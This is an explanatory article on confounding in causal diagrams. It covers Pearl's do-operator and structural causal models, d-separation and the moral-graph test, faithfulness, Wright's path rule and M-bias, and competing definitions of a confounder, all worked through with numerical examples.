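# Confounding in Causal Diagrams and the Back-Door Criterion in Machine Learning

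## Causal diagrams as descriptions of mechanisms

A causal diagram represents variables as points and direct causal influences as arrows between them. Researchers in epidemiology, economics, statistics and machine learning use these diagrams mainly to deal with confounding, a non-causal association between two variables that an analyst can mistake for an effect of one on the other. For example, people who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't, because smoking leads to both. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl published the back-door criterion, a test for determining from a diagram which sets of variables an analyst can adjust for to remove such an association.

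In machine learning, confounding distorts models' estimates of the effect of an action, such as prescribing a drug or changing a price. It also affects models that only predict, though less obviously. For example, a model that detects Parkinson's disease from the way people walk may partly be detecting their age. A distinction that ordinary probability notation cannot express helps explain what a causal diagram adds in both cases.

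### Seeing and setting

The conditional probability P(y|x) is the probability that Y equals y among the cases where X happens to equal x. Pearl writes P(y|do(x)) for the probability that Y would equal y if someone set X to x from outside.

*Causal Inference*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oxford, gives a made-up example in which 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop lung cancer. Smoking therefore predicts cancer, and cancer also predicts smoking, since most of the cancer patients in the example smoke. If smoking causes cancer and not the reverse, intervening to make people smoke raises their cancer rate, but intervening to give them cancer, with a dose of radiation for example, doesn't make them start smoking. In symbols, P(cancer|do(smokes)) = P(cancer|smokes), while P(smokes|do(cancer)) = P(smokes).

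In the first of those equations, seeing smoking and setting it give the same probability of cancer because nothing else in the example links the two. A common cause can make these probabilities differ. Suppose Z causes both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y, as with the lighters. Then P(y|x) differs from P(y). But setting X breaks the connection from Z to X, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, so P(y|do(x)) equals P(y).

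A model trained by ordinary supervised learning on passively collected data estimates P(y|x). Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the example of a seller who wants to know what will happen if the price doubles. The sales records may well include periods when the price was high, but whatever raised it, such as a shortage, may also have changed demand. More records of the same kind would make the estimate of P(y|x) more precise but would not turn it into an estimate of P(y|do(x)).

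### The diagram and the joint distribution

A causal diagram is formally a directed acyclic graph (DAG). It consists of variables, some of them joined by arrows, and following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a parent of Y. The descendants of a variable are all the variables that one can reach from it by following arrows forwards, and its ancestors are all those from which one can reach it in this way.

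Whether an effect is "direct" depends on which variables are in the diagram, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out. A vaccine's effect on survival is direct in a diagram without antibodies, but becomes indirect once someone adds antibodies between them. By convention, an analyst can leave out any causes that influence only one variable, but must include a common cause of two variables, even if nobody can measure it.

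A diagram of this kind constrains the joint probability distribution of its variables. The chain rule of probability turns any joint distribution into a product in which each variable is conditional on all the variables before it in some order. With a causal diagram the factors get shorter, because each variable needs only its parents:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of the i-th variable. For a chain A → B → C the product is P(a)P(b|a)P(c|b), and the last factor has no a in it: once B is known, A carries no further information about C. With three yes-or-no variables, an unrestricted joint distribution takes seven numbers to specify and the chain takes five.

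None of this is causal yet. The reversed chain C → B → A allows the same distributions, so no amount of data on the three variables could distinguish the two chains. For the chains to differ in meaning, their arrows must represent something more, and Pearl proposed reading them as mechanisms.

### Arrows as mechanisms

In the paper that set out the approach for statisticians, Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, treated each variable together with its parents as one physical mechanism and wrote the mechanism as an equation:

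vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, εᵢ)

The term εᵢ is a random disturbance that collects everything the analyst leaves out, and the disturbances are independent of one another. The functions can have any shape and the disturbances any distribution. A set of such equations, one per variable, is a structural causal model. The equals sign in each equation means "is determined by", so the two sides can't be swapped. Because the disturbances are independent, the equations also yield the factorisation above, and each factor P(vᵢ|paᵢ) describes one mechanism in terms of probability.

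The idea predates Pearl. The biologist Sewall Wright attached equations to path diagrams in 1921, and Trygve Haavelmo gave economists' equations a causal reading in the 1940s. In 1960, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed representing an intervention on a variable by removing its equation. Pearl dropped the standard assumption in this earlier work that the equations have a known form, such as a straight line.

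His opening example, which goes back to the statistician William Cochran, shows how a missing arrow expresses an assumption. Farmers fumigate some of their plots to control eelworms, and we want to know how much fumigation raises the oat yield. A controlled experiment is impossible because the farmers insist on choosing the plots themselves. They choose based on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured and which is strongly correlated with this year's. Laboratory analysis of the soil gives the eelworm counts before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season. In the diagram, yield has three parents: the fumigant, the eelworms left after treatment, and the eelworms at the end of the season. There is no arrow to yield from the eelworms before treatment, which represents the substantive assumption that they can harm the oats only through the later populations.

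Pearl's general point is that the assumptions are in the missing arrows. Including an arrow commits the analyst to very little, since the function behind it could be almost anything, even nearly constant. By leaving an arrow out, the analyst claims that there is no direct influence at all, and must defend that claim with knowledge of the subject, in this case eelworms and oats.

The equations are causal because they describe what happens under intervention. Each mechanism is assumed to be autonomous, meaning that it could be disrupted without disrupting the others. Setting X to x therefore means deleting the equation for X and substituting the constant x for X in the remaining equations, which otherwise stay the same. On the diagram, this removes only the arrows into X.

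The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the procedure with a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame. With the knob at 3 and everything else in order, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. Suppose someone then sets the flame to 1 by outside means, such as kerosene and a match. This removes the flame's equation but leaves the cooking equation in place, so the meat comes out rare while the gas level remains at 3. Someone who merely noticed a low flame on an intact grill would instead conclude that the knob was at 1, because observing the flame gives information about its causes that setting it does not.

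A randomised trial does in practice what removing the arrows into a treatment variable does in a causal diagram. Income, education and a doctor's judgement normally influence who takes a drug. In the trial, a coin flip replaces these influences, while the drug still affects the body in the same way.

Two systems of equations can also imply the same correlations but different effects of interventions. For example, let A, B and C be measured variables with B = pA + U and C = qA + rB + V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives C = (q + rp)A + (rU + V), which no longer contains B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar pair of systems, which fit the same observations but differ on whether setting B would change C. In the rewritten system, the disturbances of B and C share the term U, so they are no longer independent. By Pearl's convention, an analyst who believed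 this system would have to draw an unmeasured common cause of B and C. Data on A, B and C alone can't show whether B influences C directly or the two share a hidden cause.

In terms of probabilities, deleting an equation means deleting a factor. The result is the truncated factorisation:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over every variable except X

for all combinations of values in which X equals x; any other combination has probability zero. Put differently, one takes the ordinary joint distribution and divides out P(x|parents of X). Two consequences follow at once. Setting X can change the distribution of nothing but its descendants. And if the analyst has measured all the parents of X, every quantity on the right-hand side is available from passive observation, so the effect of an experiment can be computed without running it. The fumigation study falls outside that easy case,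 because one of the parents of X is last year's eelworm population. Much of the later theory deals with situations like that one.

Machine-learning researchers have adopted the scheme unchanged. In *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019) apply it to the Parkinson's problem, where age (Z) influences both whether people have the disease (Y) and how they walk (X), and the disease also affects walking. The joint distribution is P(z)P(y|z)P(x|y,z), and they treat each factor as an autonomous mechanism. The causal arrow runs from the label Y to the features X, opposite to the direction of prediction.

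### A worked example

A small invented case shows how far apart seeing and setting can be. A school offers an optional revision course before an exam. Let Z = 1 if a student already knows the material, X = 1 if the student takes the course, and Y = 1 if the student passes. Half the students know the material, so P(Z=1) = 0.5. They are the keen ones: 80% of them take the course, against 20% of the rest. The chance of passing is

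P(Y=1|x,z) = 0.1 + 0.2x + 0.5z

so the course adds 0.2 to anyone's chances and prior knowledge adds 0.5. The arrows are Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y.

Someone who sees only who took the course and who passed will compare the pass rates of students who did and didn't take it. Half of all students take the course, and by Bayes' rule 80% of those who do already knew the material, so their pass rate is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70. Of those who don't, only 20% knew the material, so their pass rate is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20. The course therefore appears to raise the pass rate by 0.50.

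Now let the school assign the course. The factor P(x|z) drops out of the product, which leaves P(z)P(y|x,z), and summing over z gives the simplest case of the adjustment formula:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x,z)P(z), summed over the values of z

The share of students with prior knowledge is 0.5 whatever the school decides. With the course, the pass rate is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. Without it, the rate is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the course raises the pass rate by 0.20.

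| | Share with Z = 1 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing X = 1 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Seeing X = 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Setting X = 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Setting X = 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The two calculations differ only in the weight on z, which is P(z|x) when x is observed and P(z) when x is set. The spurious 0.30 is the effect of prior knowledge, 0.5, times the gap in prior knowledge between the groups, 0.8 − 0.2. A model used only for prediction would still be right to use the full 0.50, because 0.70 and 0.20 are the correct numbers for guessing who passed from the attendance list, as long as students keep choosing for themselves whether to attend.

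The data alone cannot show that 0.50 is wrong, even though they include Z. Choosing between 0.20 and 0.50 also requires knowing when the test of knowledge, Z, took place. If students took it after the course, the arrow would run from X to Z, but the joint distribution could be identical: half the students take the course, 80% of them do well on the test, and so on. The course would then improve knowledge, and knowledge would improve the exam result, so setting X would give 0.70 and 0.20, and the true effect would be 0.50. Pearl observes that the original three-arrow diagram has no testable implications, since every pair of variables has an arrow between them and no independence is left to check.

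Many statisticians express the same assumptions in terms of potential outcomes. Each student has two, Y(1) with the course and Y(0) without it, at most one of which is ever observed. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin's condition of ignorability (1983) requires X to be independent of these potential outcomes, either outright or among people with the same value of Z. In a structural causal model, Y(x) is the value the equation for Y gives when X is set to x, so the condition is easy to check in the example. Without the course, the students who took it would have passed at a rate of 0.50, compared with 0.20 for those who did not take it. Outright ignorability therefore fails, and the difference between the two rates is exactly the spurious 0.30. Among students who knew the material, the rate without the course is 0.6 in both groups, and among the others it is 0.1 in both, so ignorability holds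 given Z. Pearl showed that a test on the diagram can replace such judgements about unseen outcomes, which are hard to make directly once there are more than a few variables. Researchers have been slow to change their habits, and in a later commentary Pearl complained that ignorability assumptions "still dominate large islands of research".

### Can mechanisms change one at a time?

All of this relies on being able to replace one equation and keep the rest. Philosophers call this property modularity, and the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright denies that causal systems have it in general. Her best-known example is a toaster. *Modularity* (Cartwright, 2001) describes a design in which heat expands a sensor, the sensor closes a circuit, and a solenoid pulls a catch that releases a lever. The lever then pushes the toast rack open and breaks the circuit. The lever causes the rack to move,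 but no cause can move the rack alone, because the rack is bolted to the lever.

Cartwright thinks that calling the bolt the missing cause confuses the causes at work inside a toaster with the facts that make it a toaster of that design. Even if the bolt did count as a cause, it would hardly be independent of the other design facts, such as the placement of the sensor and the trip plate, since they all come from the same plan. She adds that if modularity were part of what causation means, nobody could build a bomb that can't be defused, or seal a device so tightly that no one could reach one part without disturbing them all. Such things may be impossible to build, but it seems odd for a definition of causation to rule them out.

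Cartwright distinguishes two versions of modularity and attributes the second to Pearl. The first requires each effect to have a cause of its own that can move it through its whole range while the system stays intact. The second requires, for each effect, a possible alternative system that differs only in the law for that effect. The toaster example is directed at the first version and is much weaker against the second, because a mechanic can unbolt the rack and clamp it in place, and the lever will still break the circuit. Cartwright's only objection to the second version is that she sees no grounds for assuming that a suitable alternative always exists. That objection is fair, and the sealed device supports it better than the toaster does.

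A defender of Pearl can say that an intervention on X only replaces the equation for X on paper, so nobody has to be able to carry it out. James Woodward, who is a party to the dispute, calls this a "setting" intervention in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry and contrasts it with accounts that require an intervention to be possible in some sense. Woodward defines an intervention as an outside cause of X that takes complete control of X, affects Y only through X, has no causes in common with Y by other routes, and leaves Y's other causes unchanged. He counts an intervention as possible if it is coherent within a well-supported theory, even if physics rules it out.

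Daniel Hausman and Woodward defended the framework's causal Markov condition, which holds that a variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. This condition underlies the factorisation into P(variable|parents). *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (Hausman and Woodward, 1999) argued that the condition is implicit in the idea that people can use causes to manipulate their effects, so anyone who rejects the condition must also reject that idea. Cartwright's criticism was partly successful, and *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (Hausman and Woodward, 2004) acknowledged gaps in the argument and rebuilt it. A companion paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (Hausman and Woodward, 2004), added that a violation would mean correlations arising spontaneously, with no causal source, which few people who think of causes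 as means of manipulation would accept.

Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, replied that their premise states only that any relation that passes a certain test is causal, which is different from and weaker than the claim that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. She also held that their proof was invalid. A later account, *A Theory of Structural Determination*, defines a correct structural equations model so that it must be modular, which leaves the disagreement over whether a given model is correct.

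Estimating a particular effect, though, requires much less than universal modularity. The truncated factorisation removes a single factor, so the analyst need only assume that X could be set without changing how the other variables respond. Even this assumption can fail in ordinary ways. If the school makes its revision course compulsory, the classes double in size and the teacher has half the time for each student. The chance of passing may then no longer be 0.1 + 0.2x + 0.5z, in which case the predicted pass rate of 0.55 is wrong. Nobody could have detected this from the records of the years when the course was optional.

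## Active and blocked paths

A path is any sequence of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. The effects of an intervention travel only forwards along the arrows, but associations can also travel backwards. In the lighter example, a path leads from lighters back to smoking and then forwards to cancer.

Whether a path carries an association depends on how the arrows meet at each variable along it and which variables the analyst conditions on. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases with the same value of it, or including it in a regression. Greenland and Pearl (2017) point out in *Causal Diagrams* that researchers use "control" to mean both conditioning on a variable and setting its value in an experiment.

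### Chains, forks and colliders

In a chain, the arrows run the same way through the middle variable, and conditioning on that variable blocks the path. *Bayesian Networks*, a set of course notes, gives the example smoking → tar in the lungs → lung cancer. Smoking and cancer are associated along this path. But if this is the only path between them, then among people with equal amounts of tar, knowing who smokes does not help predict who has cancer.

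In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the two ends, as in lighters ← smoking → cancer. The ends are associated, but conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path. Among smokers alone, or non-smokers alone, carrying a lighter doesn't predict cancer.

A collider is a variable at which two arrowheads meet. Unlike other variables on a path, it blocks the path by default, and conditioning on it opens the path. In an example from the course notes *Conditional Independence and d-Separation*, a cafeteria puts out its wet-floor sign if it rains outside or if someone spills tea inside. Rain and spilled tea are unrelated, and the path rain → sign ← tea carries no association. But if the sign is out and nobody spilled tea, it must have rained, so conditioning on the sign makes rain and spilled tea associated.

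Researchers call this explaining away, or Berkson's paradox. In *Linear Models*, Pearl (2013) complains that experienced reviewers at reputable journals have rejected papers because they didn't believe such a bias could exist.

The new association can be negative or positive. Greenland and Pearl give the example of two independent variables A and B, each 0 or 1, with C = A + B. When C = 1, exactly one of A and B is 1, so they are perfectly negatively associated. *Bayesian Networks* uses the example of a bell that rings when two fair coins land the same way up. When the bell rings, the coins match, so their association is perfectly positive.

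### Descendants of colliders, and selection

Conditioning on an effect of a collider also opens the path, because the effect carries information about the collider, but the resulting dependence is usually weaker than when conditioning on the collider itself. Suppose a bell rings exactly when two fair coins match, and someone in the next room reports correctly, nine times out of ten, whether it rang. The coins match in 90% of the tosses for which she reports a ring, compared with 50% of all tosses and 100% of those in which the bell rang.

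Analysts often condition on a collider unintentionally because it determined which cases entered their data. *Directed Graphical Models*, a chapter of Oxford lecture notes, gives an example in which academic and sporting ability are unrelated in the general population, but either may be enough to get a person into the elite University of "Yarvard". Suppose one applicant in ten is a gifted scholar, one in ten is a gifted athlete, the two gifts are independent, and Yarvard admits everyone who has at least one of them. Then 10% of the admitted scholars are athletes, compared with all of the other admitted students. A researcher with only the university's records will find a strong negative association between the two gifts.

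Greenland and Pearl recommend adding a variable to the diagram for selection into the study, equal to 1 for everyone selected. The analyst only has data on people for whom it equals 1, so two variables that both affect selection may be associated in the data even if nothing else connects them. In the Yarvard example, adjusting for other variables cannot remove this association, because admission is the only variable on the path between the two gifts. The physician and statistician Joseph Berkson described the problem in 1946 for hospital data, where either of two unrelated diseases can put a patient in the hospital. The same problem applies to training a model on hospital records.

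### The d-separation test

Real diagrams have longer paths, and more than one of them. The d-separation criterion combines the rules for chains, forks and colliders into a single test (the d stands for "directional"). Pearl defines it for three sets of variables X, Y and Z that have no members in common. The set Z blocks a path between a member of X and a member of Y if there is a variable w on the path for which one of these conditions holds:

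- (i) two arrowheads on the path meet at w, and Z contains neither w nor any of its descendants;
- (ii) two arrowheads on the path do not meet at w, and Z contains w.

Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. A path is active only if it is open at every variable along it, so blocking it at one variable is enough.

Lauritzen, Dawid and colleagues, in *Independence properties of directed markov fields* (1990), gave a different test that always produces the same answer:

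1. Delete every variable except those in X, Y and Z and their ancestors.
2. Draw a line between any two remaining variables that have a child in common.
3. Drop all the arrowheads.
4. Check whether Z cuts X off from Y, so that every route between them passes through Z.

The graph left after step 3 is the "moral graph", so called because step 2 marries the parents.

*Markov properties for directed acyclic graphs* (Lauritzen, 2003) presents both tests side by side on a diagram with seven numbered variables. The arrows are 1 → 2, 1 → 3, 2 → 4, 2 → 5, 3 → 5, 3 → 6, 5 → 6, 4 → 7, 5 → 7 and 6 → 7. Do variables 3 and 5 together d-separate 4 from 6?

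To apply Pearl's definition, we list the paths between 4 and 6. All the arrows at 7 point into it, so it has no descendants and is a collider on every path that passes through it. That leaves four paths that do not pass through 7.

| Path | Conditioning on 5 only | Conditioning on 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ← 2 → 5 → 6 | blocked at 5 | blocked at 5 |
| 4 ← 2 → 5 ← 3 → 6 | active | blocked at 3 |
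| 4 ← 2 ← 1 → 3 → 6 | active | blocked at 3 |
| 4 ← 2 ← 1 → 3 → 5 → 6 | blocked at 5 | blocked at 3 and 5 |
| any path through 7 | blocked at 7 | blocked at 7 |

So variables 3 and 5 together d-separate 4 from 6, but 5 alone does not. Whether a variable is a collider depends on the path. Variable 5 is a collider on the path in the second row but not on the path in the first, so conditioning on it opens the second path and blocks the first.

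For the moral-graph test, we keep 3, 4, 5 and 6 and their ancestors 1 and 2, and delete 7. Variables 2 and 3 share the child 5, so we draw a line between them. The parents of 6, which are 3 and 5, are already connected. We then remove the arrowheads. Variable 4 connects only to 2, which also connects to 1, 3 and 5, and the only other connection from 1 is to 3. Every route from 4 to 6 therefore passes through 3 or 5, so conditioning on both again separates 4 from 6. If we condition on 5 alone, the route 4 – 2 – 3 – 6 remains open through the line we added between 2 and 3.

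Lauritzen calls the moral-graph test "sometimes (but not always) easier to use". When working by hand, it saves listing the paths, which soon become too numerous. A computer can also avoid listing them by using the algorithm that Geiger, Verma and Pearl (1989) gave in *d-Separation*. It searches outwards from X one arrow at a time and skips any step that would pass through a blocked variable. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of arrows.

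### What the test guarantees

If Z d-separates X from Y in a diagram, then X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises according to the diagram, regardless of the form of the functions or the distribution of the disturbances. Geiger and colleagues also state that d-separation is complete, meaning that if Z does not d-separate X from Y, at least one such distribution makes them dependent given Z. So d-separation finds every independence that follows from the arrows alone.

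An analyst can use this to test a diagram. If the seven-variable diagram is right and the mechanisms are linear, a regression of variable 6 on 3, 4 and 5 must give 4 a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling error. The blog post *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), from Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, recommends the criterion for this kind of prediction. A clearly non-zero coefficient would count against the diagram, but a coefficient of zero wouldn't prove it, since other diagrams imply the same thing. *Directed Graphical Models* shows that two diagrams imply the same independences if and only if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders between unjoined parents. An analyst therefore can't use the data to tell a chain from a fork on the same three variables, but can tell either from a collider.

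The guarantee also works in only one direction. An active path allows an association without making one certain, because associations along different paths can cancel. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) retells an example that Germund Hesslow published in 1976. Birth control pills (X) can cause thrombosis (Y) directly, but they also prevent pregnancy (Z), which is itself a cause of thrombosis. Suppose the equations are

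Z = −aX + ε₁ and Y = bZ + abX + ε₂.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = bε₁ + ε₂, which does not contain X. Women who take the pill would therefore have thrombosis exactly as often as women who don't, even though the diagram has two active paths from X to Y.

Faithfulness is the assumption that this doesn't happen. A distribution is faithful to a diagram if its only independences are those that d-separation implies. Many causal discovery algorithms, which try to reconstruct the diagram from data, assume faithfulness. Given data from Hesslow's example, such an algorithm would find that pills and thrombosis are independent overall but dependent given pregnancy. It could then return the diagram pills → pregnancy ← thrombosis, which has the same independences but absurdly makes thrombosis a cause of pregnancy.

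The usual defence of assuming faithfulness is that exact cancellation is very unlikely. Proofs from the 1990s show that if the parameters of a linear Gaussian or discrete model are drawn at random, the probability of an unfaithful distribution is zero. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) extends the idea to distributions of any form. Among the distributions compatible with a given diagram, every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and every faithful distribution remains faithful under small enough changes.

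But with finite data, a correlation of 0.005 is hard to tell from zero. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, drew the coefficients of linear models uniformly between −1 and 1 and asked how often some correlation that should be non-zero falls below a small threshold. They found that this can happen surprisingly often, even with ten variables, an average of two neighbours each and a threshold of 0.01. Experiments in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) also showed that apparent violations of faithfulness can be very common.

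Some systems are also designed so that effects cancel. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, opening a window lets in cold air, but a thermostat turns up the heating and the room temperature stays the same. An argument that assumes random parameters has little force here, because an engineer chose them to cancel.

According to *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026), d-separation implies independence by construction once a researcher has adopted a structural causal model, but the reverse inference relies on faithfulness, which can still fail. Removing confounding requires only the first inference. Greenland and Pearl note that faithfulness matters there only for avoiding unnecessary adjustment. Without it, an analyst might adjust for a variable that the diagram calls for but that makes no difference because of cancellation.

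### Wright's rule and the M-shaped graph

The d-separation criterion can show that two variables are independent, but not how strongly they are associated if they aren't. For linear models, Sewall Wright had a way to calculate this in the 1920s. Suppose each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus a disturbance, the disturbances are independent, and every variable is standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1. Write each weight beside its arrow. Then

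correlation of X and Y = the sum, over all paths between them without colliders, of the product of the coefficients along each path.

The correlation between two variables is the sum, over the active paths between them, of the product of the path coefficients along each path. Wright called this an "easily remembered principle" in *Statistical Methods in Biology*. Suppose a diagram has the arrows X → Y, Z → Y and Z → X, with coefficients a, b and c. The active paths from X to Y are the direct arrow and the fork through Z, so the correlation is a + bc. If a = −0.2 and b = c = 0.6, the correlation is −0.2 + 0.36 = 0.16, which is positive even though X lowers Y.

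To find the correlation given a third variable, one first uses Wright's rule for each pair and then applies the standard formula for a partial correlation, where ρ stands for a correlation:

ρ(X,Y given Z) = [ρ(X,Y) − ρ(X,Z)ρ(Y,Z)] / √[(1 − ρ(X,Z)²)(1 − ρ(Y,Z)²)]

The M-shaped graph shows how much association a collider can create in this way:

X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y

X has no effect on Y, and they have no common cause. Let all four coefficients be 0.7. The only path between X and Y contains the collider Z, so their correlation is 0. The path from X to Z is a fork through U₁, so their correlation is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and by symmetry that of Y and Z is also 0.49. Therefore

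ρ(X,Y given Z) = (0 − 0.49 × 0.49) / (1 − 0.49²) = −0.2401 / 0.7599 ≈ −0.32.

Adjusting for Z produces a moderate negative association between X and Y, even though the two are unrelated. This happens because U₁ and U₂ together account for 0.98 of Z's variance of 1, so among cases with the same Z, a high U₁ must go with a low U₂. Their correlation within those cases is −0.96 by the same formula, and this association carries over to X and Y. Conditioning on U₁ or U₂ as well as Z blocks the path again and returns the correlation between X and Y to 0.

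The association shrinks quickly as the arrows get weaker. It is about −0.07 with coefficients of 0.5 and below 0.01 in size with coefficients of 0.3, which is one reason statisticians disagree about how much this "M-bias" matters in practice. Z is correlated with both X and Y and may precede them in time, so some traditional definitions would count it as a confounder.

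## What makes a variable a confounder

The traditional definitions go wrong when they move from defining confounding to defining confounders. Confounding is a property of X and Y together. It occurs when ignorability fails, meaning that X isn't independent of the potential outcomes of Y. A confounder is a single variable that researchers attribute the confounding to.

In the school example the step is harmless, because prior knowledge is the only variable besides X and Y, and adjusting for it removes all confounding. With more variables, an analyst may need to adjust for two of them together, or for either one of two, and adjusting for some variables does harm unless the analyst also adjusts for others. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) found in *On the definition of a confounder* that researchers had agreed on a formal definition of "confounding" but not of "confounder". They collected and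 tested six candidate definitions.

### Six candidate definitions

Some of the candidate definitions use a sufficient adjustment set, which is a set of variables given which ignorability holds. The set is minimal if none of its proper subsets is sufficient. A back-door path is a path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y. Pearl proved that no confounding remains if variables that X doesn't affect block all the back-door paths.

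VanderWeele and Shpitser consider variables whose values are already settled when X occurs. Such a variable Z is a confounder if:

1. for some set S of other variables, Z is associated with X given S, and with Y given S and X;
2. Z blocks a back-door path from X to Y;
3. Z belongs to every minimal sufficient adjustment set;
4. Z belongs to at least one minimal sufficient adjustment set;
5. for some S, adjusting for S and Z gives an estimate of the average effect closer to the truth than adjusting for S alone;
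6. for some S, adjusting for S and Z gives a different estimate from adjusting for S alone.

In each case S may be empty. The first candidate generalises the traditional definition, and the rest come from remarks that their writers mostly didn't intend as definitions. It was easy to switch between these definitions. In one 2008 article, for example, the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán describes a confounder as a variable that can block a back-door path, as one that is necessary to eliminate the bias, and as one that can reduce it.

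The sixth candidate has a practical form, the "10 percent rule", under which analysts drop a variable if adjusting for it changes the estimate by no more than 10%. Greenland, Robins and Pearl note that some researchers use "confounding" to mean this kind of change, which is technically called noncollapsibility.

### Two requirements

VanderWeele and Shpitser argue that people who talk about confounders assume that adjusting for all of them should remove the confounding, and that adjusting for each one should help in some context. "Help" can mean that adding a confounder Z to some set S of adjustment variables eliminates the confounding, or only that it reduces the bias, so they check both. "All of them" means all the confounders on the diagram, measured or unmeasured.

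| Z is a confounder if it… | Does adjusting for all of them remove confounding? | Does each one help in some context? | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| is associated with X and Y | Yes, given faithfulness | No | Middle of the M-graph |
| blocks a back-door path | Yes | No | A test that tracks the real common cause |
| is in every minimal sufficient set | No | Yes | Two variables on one back-door path |
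| is in some minimal sufficient set | Yes | Yes | None |
| reduces bias | No | Reduces bias, but may never eliminate it | Two biases that cancel |
| changes the estimate | No | No | Cancelling biases; middle of the M-graph |

### The counterexamples

The M-graph, X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y, is a counterexample to the definition by association. Z meets the definition, but adjusting for it never reduces bias, whatever other variables we adjust for. If they include U₁ or U₂, also adjusting for Z has no effect on bias. Otherwise, it creates bias.

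The definition by back-door paths fails less obviously. VanderWeele and Shpitser's counterexample has the arrows Z₁ → Z₂, Z₁ → X, Z₂ → X, Z₁ → Y and X → Y, and their numbers fit the following story. Half the patients with a sore throat have a bacterial infection (Z₁ = 1) and the rest have a viral one. A rapid test (Z₂) comes back positive for 80% of the bacterial cases and 20% of the viral ones. Doctors prescribe an antibiotic (X) mostly on the basis of their own examination, but a positive test makes them a little more willing:

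P(X=1|z₁,z₂) = 0.1 + 0.6z₁ + 0.1z₂

Half the viral patients recover within a week (Y = 1) with or without the antibiotic. Among the bacterial patients, 75% recover with it and 25% without it. The antibiotic therefore raises the recovery rate by 0.5 in the bacterial half of the patients and doesn't change it in the viral half, so the true average effect is 0.250.

A raw comparison of treated and untreated patients gives 0.2667, which the paper truncates to 0.266, because 87% of the treated patients have bacterial infections, compared with 20% of the untreated. The test blocks the back-door path X ← Z₂ ← Z₁ → Y, so it is a confounder by this definition. But adjusting for the test alone gives 0.269, which is further from the true effect than the raw comparison. The adjusted comparison overstates the effect among patients with a negative test (0.178 instead of 0.1) and understates it among those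 with a positive test (0.360 instead of 0.4), and these errors only partly cancel. Adjusting for the type of infection gives exactly 0.250, and also adjusting for the test doesn't change the result.

The extra error is tiny. With other numbers on the same diagram, adjusting for the test could reduce the bias, but it could never eliminate it, because the path X ← Z₁ → Y doesn't pass through the test. The 10 percent rule also fails in this example. Adjusting for the type of infection changes the estimate by only about 6%, from 0.267 to 0.250, so an analyst who followed the rule would leave out the one variable that removes the confounding.

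Requiring a confounder to belong to every minimal sufficient set is too strict. In the diagram X ← Z₁ ← Z₂ → Y, with another arrow from X to Y, adjusting for either Z₁ or Z₂ blocks the back-door path. Each forms a minimal sufficient set by itself, so neither belongs to every such set. Under this definition there are then no confounders, even though X and Y are confounded. Worse, the diagram is still correct without Z₁, but leaving Z₁ out makes Z₂ a confounder. Under the other five definitions, a variable that is a confounder in one correct diagram is still a confounder in any correct diagram with more detail.

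The definition by reduced bias fails when two errors cancel. In another of VanderWeele and Shpitser's examples, half the population has Z = 1, and 75% of these people take a treatment, compared with 25% of the rest. The risk of the outcome is

P(Y=1|x,z) = 0.4 − 0.4z − 0.3x + 0.8xz

| | True risk | Risk in the raw data |
|---|---|---|
| With treatment | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Without treatment | 0.2 | 0.3 |
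| Difference | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both risks are off by 0.1, but the difference between them is correct. Since adjusting for Z can't improve the difference, the definition implies that Z, the only candidate, isn't a confounder. But without adjusting for Z, both risks and their ratio are still wrong. The true ratio is 1.5, and the raw data give 1.33. So under this definition, a variable can be a confounder on one scale and not on another.

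The same example is a problem for defining a confounder as a variable that changes the estimate when adjusted for, since adjusting for Z leaves the difference at 0.1. That definition also wrongly counts the middle variable of the M-graph as a confounder, because adjusting for it changes the estimate. With odds ratios, the estimate can change even when there is no confounding. Suppose a trial assigns a treatment by coin flip, and the patients fall into two equally large groups. The treatment raises the chance of recovery from 0.1 to 0.5 in one group and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the other, so the odds ratio is 9 in each. For all patients together, the chance rises from 0.3 to 0.7, which gives an odds ratio of 5.4. Adjusting for the group changes the estimate, even though the unadjusted odds ratio is correct.

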